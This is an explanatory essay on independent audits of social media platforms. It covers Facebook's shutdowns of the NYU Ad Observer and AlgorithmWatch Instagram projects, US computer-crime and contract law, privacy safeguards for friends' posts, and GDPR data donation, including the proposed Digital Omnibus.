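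A small check can be enough to detect a large fault. If a dataset left out half of all users, as Facebook's did, the chance that ten randomly chosen participants all appear in it is 1 in 1,024. But researchers must be able to look those participants up in the dataset. Meta currently forbids linking its research data to outside data without written approval, and TikTok forbids it at the level of individual users, as Bekavac and Mayer note.

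X's plan includes an independent audit of its new arrangements for researchers. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare what the API returns with what users see. An auditor who checked only for an application form and a fee waiver could miss large gaps in the API's data.

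## What can platforms and the law do to stop or help these audits?

Researchers can audit a platform without its help, but the platform can still obstruct them. In 2021 Facebook acted against two projects that recorded users' feeds, citing privacy as a reason both times.

### The NYU researchers' accounts

Ad Observer, the NYU extension, sent researchers the ads from its volunteers' Facebook feeds. *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021) gives Facebook's account of the dispute. Facebook warned the researchers in the summer of 2020 that the extension would break its terms of service. In October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop. In early 2021 it offered them data on how advertisers had targeted political ads before the 2020 election, but they declined the offer. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts, pages and apps.

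WHDH's *Facebook shuts out NYU academics' research on political ads* reports that, according to the researchers, Facebook shut them out hours after Laura Edelson told the company that she and her colleague Damon McCoy were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove a motive, because Facebook had threatened to act ten months earlier. Gizmodo reported that the shutdown cut off more than two dozen researchers and journalists from data.

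Facebook objected on privacy grounds that the extension gathered usernames, profile links and the explanations of why a user saw an ad. Some of this was not public, and some concerned people who had never installed the extension. Clark also cited an FTC privacy order, but the FTC called the claim about the order "inaccurate" and encouraged Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research (AlgorithmWatch, 2021).

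In NYU Tandon's *Facebook boots NYU disinformation researchers off its platform*, Edelson replied that the team collected only ads and public information. A lawyer for the researchers, quoted by Flux (2021), said that "the whole point of advertising is that it is intended to be public". Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it, said the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends. The explanations of why a volunteer saw an ad describe that volunteer, who had agreed to share them. Facebook's privacy case against the extension was therefore weak. The data Facebook offered were a poor substitute because they covered only ads it already counted as political, while the extension could find political ads that Facebook had missed.

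### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, launched a browser add-on to study Instagram, which Facebook also owns. About 1,500 volunteers installed it over 14 months. AlgorithmWatch's *Help us unveil the secrets of Instagram’s algorithm* describes how each volunteer followed three chosen accounts, and how the add-on opened the volunteer's feed at intervals and recorded which of those accounts' posts appeared. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably favoured pictures showing people's bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both findings.

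In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. Facebook said the project broke its terms against collecting data "using automated means", and that it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. On 13 July it ended the project and deleted its data, because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. A Facebook spokesperson said, "We did not threaten to sue them," in *Big Tech Giant Allegedly Shuts Down Project by Threatening the Research Group*, a story carried by The Western Journal.

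Facebook also claimed that the add-on violated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it collected data from people whose pictures appeared in volunteers' feeds. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in the published code. This only partly answers the objection, because the data had still left the volunteer's computer and outsiders couldn't confirm that the server ran the published code. Deleting the data inside the browser would have been a better defence.

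No court ruled on either dispute.

### Contracts, computer-crime law and extension stores

A platform's terms of service are a contract with its users, and the platform can enforce them by closing accounts, without going to court. It can also change the terms. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that Facebook needed to give only 30 days' notice to forbid a research method.

US researchers used to fear that running sock puppets under false names could lead to prosecution, not just a lost account. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and it also lets companies sue. Researchers worried that breaking a website's terms might count as exceeding authorized access. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal judge concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a site's terms was not a crime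 under it. AlgorithmWatch told its volunteers that this case had made the American position clear, but that was too optimistic, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, two months before Facebook disabled the NYU accounts. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that people exceed authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose doesn't count. By this logic, Ines doesn't commit a computer crime by recording a feed that Facebook sends her.

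The ruling left some risk, because the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put data off limits or whether a contract can too. In 2016, an appeals court had held that the company Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to log in to Facebook after the platform told it to stop, even though users had given it permission. An extension that reads pages already in the volunteer's browser resembles that case less than one that opens feeds on its own.

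Platforms can also sue for breach of contract, even when scraping isn't a computer crime. In the best-known scraping case, the analytics company hiQ won an appeals ruling in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't a computer crime, but later that year the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

The EU's Digital Services Act limits what a platform can put in its terms. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. But much of Ines's feed isn't public, so this limit helps researchers who study posts more than it helps those who record feeds.

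Google and Mozilla, which run the main extension stores, can stop a project too. In 2025, Google's Chrome Web Store rules let an extension collect browsing activity only if a feature visible to the user needed it. A study can offer one, such as a report on the participant's own feed. Google also required all of an extension's code to be in the package it reviews, so its review can delay repairs after a platform changes its page. Firefox users can install an add-on from a file outside the store, as some of AlgorithmWatch's volunteers did, but Mozilla still has to sign it.

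### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would protect researchers from legal claims if they followed set rules, for instance on consent and data security. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, asked Facebook to write one into its terms for journalists and researchers. Facebook could have done so voluntarily, and the FTC's reaction to the NYU case suggests that the agency's privacy order did not prevent it.

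The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would have protected researchers who use automated tools to collect platform data, as long as they met privacy safeguards. Senators introduced it in 2021 and again in 2023, but the second version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Protection from lawsuits would have helped AlgorithmWatch more than the NYU team. AlgorithmWatch gave up because it feared going to court. Facebook stopped the NYU team's access by closing accounts, and a safe harbour against legal claims would not necessarily prevent a platform from doing that.

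The strongest objection to a safe harbour for researchers is that someone has to decide who counts as one. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's quiz app collected data from about 270,000 Facebook users and their friends, up to 87 million people in all, and the data reached a political consultancy. A good safe harbour would therefore depend on what researchers collect and how they protect it, as well as where they work.

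### Friends who never agreed

The quiz app is an extreme case, but even careful audits can collect data about people who haven't agreed to it. Suppose Paul tells his Facebook friends that he has lost his job, and one of them, Ines, is taking part in a study that records her feed. She has agreed to the recording, but Paul doesn't know about the study, so he can't object or ask the researchers to delete his post.

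Facebook already uses Paul's post to rank feeds, and Ines could have shown it to a researcher on her phone. But a permanent copy in a searchable database is more dangerous, because it might leak or someone might combine it with posts that other participants saw. The argument for recording posts is strong for newspapers and politicians, who publish to reach strangers, but much weaker for someone writing to friends.

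European law doesn't always require Paul's consent. Under the GDPR, researchers can sometimes rely on the public interest or on "legitimate interests" instead, if they apply safeguards. Even when these grounds allow them to collect his post, an ethical study should take only the parts it needs.

The simplest safeguard is to discard friends' posts on the participant's device, but this can distort the results. Suppose Ines sees 50 posts, 20 of them from friends. Ten of the 50 are about the election, and 6 of those 10 come from friends. Without her friends' posts, researchers would count 4 election posts out of 30, or 13 percent, when the true share is 20 percent. The extension could instead replace each friend's post with a placeholder, such as "friend's post, position 7". Researchers would then know how many posts were removed and where they appeared, but not what they were about.

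Software on the device can also label each post before discarding the text, so researchers learn that a post concerned the election without reading it, but they can't check the label. Suppose a participant sees 1,000 posts from friends, 50 of them about the election. A classifier that finds 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would report about 88 election posts, more than half of them mistakes. Researchers can test the classifier on public posts first, although people write differently to their friends. Researchers also can't go back to the text if a new question arises, such as how many people saw a rumour that nobody knew about when the study began.

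AlgorithmWatch used a third method for the accounts its volunteers followed. It replaced each name with a code from a one-way hash function, which always turns the same name into the same code but can't be reversed. Researchers could see that two volunteers followed the same account, but not which account it was. But anyone with a list of likely names can run them through the same function and look for matches. AlgorithmWatch offered to find volunteers' data if they supplied their usernames, which shows that the records were not anonymous to someone who knew a name. Adding a secret key to the function makes guessing much harder, as long as nobody steals the key.

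### The right to a copy of one's data

Exported files avoid much of the argument over terms and scraping, because the participant asks the platform for the data. Two rights in the GDPR support this:

- **Access (Article 15)** entitles people to a copy of all the personal data that a company processes about them, and to information such as why it uses the data and who receives them.
- **Portability (Article 20)** covers data that people have provided to a company, if the company processes them automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. They can have these in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have the company send them straight to someone else.

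If Facebook has inferred that Ines is interested in politics, the right of access covers that inference, but the right to data portability generally doesn't. Neither right entitles her to all the data Facebook holds about Paul.

In *Fulfilling data access obligations*, Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) want platforms to let users authorize a direct transfer of their data to researchers. Ines could then approve the transfer of, for example, one month of exposure data without having to download and upload a file herself.

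### Fourteen problems with exported files

Hase and colleagues collected the problems researchers had in 12 data donation projects between 2018 and 2024. They also requested files from six platforms in 2023 and 2024 to see how the process worked.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Users can't request the file wherever they use the platform | YouTube's app users had to switch to a browser |
| 2. Screens and identity checks vary | X could ask for a copy of an identity document |
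| 3. Users can't choose what to include | Some files were too large for participants to upload |
| 4. File formats differ | Participants may pick one that research software can't easily read |
| 5. One request isn't enough | WhatsApp users had to export each chat separately |
| 6. Nobody tells users that the file is ready | TikTok sent no notice in earlier years |
| 7. The file expires | Facebook's and Instagram's did after four days |
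| 8. Platforms don't state whether the file is complete | Researchers in all 12 projects could not tell |
| 9. They don't explain its structure | Google's file names changed with the user's language |
| 10. They don't explain their measurements | A Google file had people walking 200 km in 30 minutes |
| 11. They don't announce changes | Google changed its file formats during a study |
| 12. Activities are missing | Files often omitted total time on the platform |
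| 13. Details of content are missing | YouTube gave links or codes for followed accounts, not names |
| 14. Context is missing | Files don't show whether the platform recommended a video or a friend sent it |

The main effect of the first seven problems is that researchers lose participants. If a file is ready on Monday and the participant reads the email on Saturday, a four-day limit has already passed. Some of these problems had eased by May 2024, when TikTok sent notifications and only X and YouTube still required a browser.

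The last seven affect what researchers can conclude. For an audit, the missing context is the worst of these, because if a file lists what Paul watched but not how he found it, researchers can't separate the recommender's influence from that of his own searches.

Hase and colleagues attribute most of the problems to platforms breaking the GDPR. This is convincing for missing data, since Article 15 covers everything the company processes about a person. It is less clear that an awkward file format is a breach, because the right of access doesn't explicitly require a machine-readable one. Most of the projects were in Western Europe, and the list of problems doesn't show how often they occur.

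### Would the Digital Omnibus narrow the right of access?

Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, companies may refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, a request could also count as excessive if the person abuses their GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

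René Mahieu's *The Ominous Omnibus* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes two readings of the sentence. It may mean only that companies can refuse abusive requests, which they already can, or it may mean that requesting data for any purpose other than data protection is abuse. On the second reading, a platform could refuse people who want their data so they can give it to researchers. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*, the proposal's explanatory text would also treat "overly broad" requests as excessive and require companies to prove abuse only to a "reasonable level".

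The EU's Court of Justice has so far taken a narrower view of abuse. It first ruled, in a case about medical records, that people don't need to give a reason for requesting their data. In a later case, an optician suspected a man of making access requests to many companies in order to claim compensation. The Court held that even a first request can be excessive, but only if the company shows that the person meant to engineer a claim, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* reports, and data donors don't make requests for that purpose.

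The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have moved towards the Court's view. Its June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), included an explanatory passage that ties refusals to an "abusive intention" the company can demonstrate. That wording would protect ordinary data donors. On 21 October the member states agreed on a position that still includes changes to how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

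None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council will follow, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The part of the package that took effect in July 2026 amended the EU's AI Act but did not change the right of access. In October the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, so the wording could change again.

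If the broad reading became law, platforms might keep their download buttons, since they can't tell from a click why someone wants the data. Requests for data that the standard file leaves out would be at greater risk. Facebook once told the privacy campaigner Max Schrems that its download tool gave him everything "relevant" and that his request for the rest was excessive. Austria's Supreme Court rejected that argument, but the Commission's wording could let companies make a new version of it.
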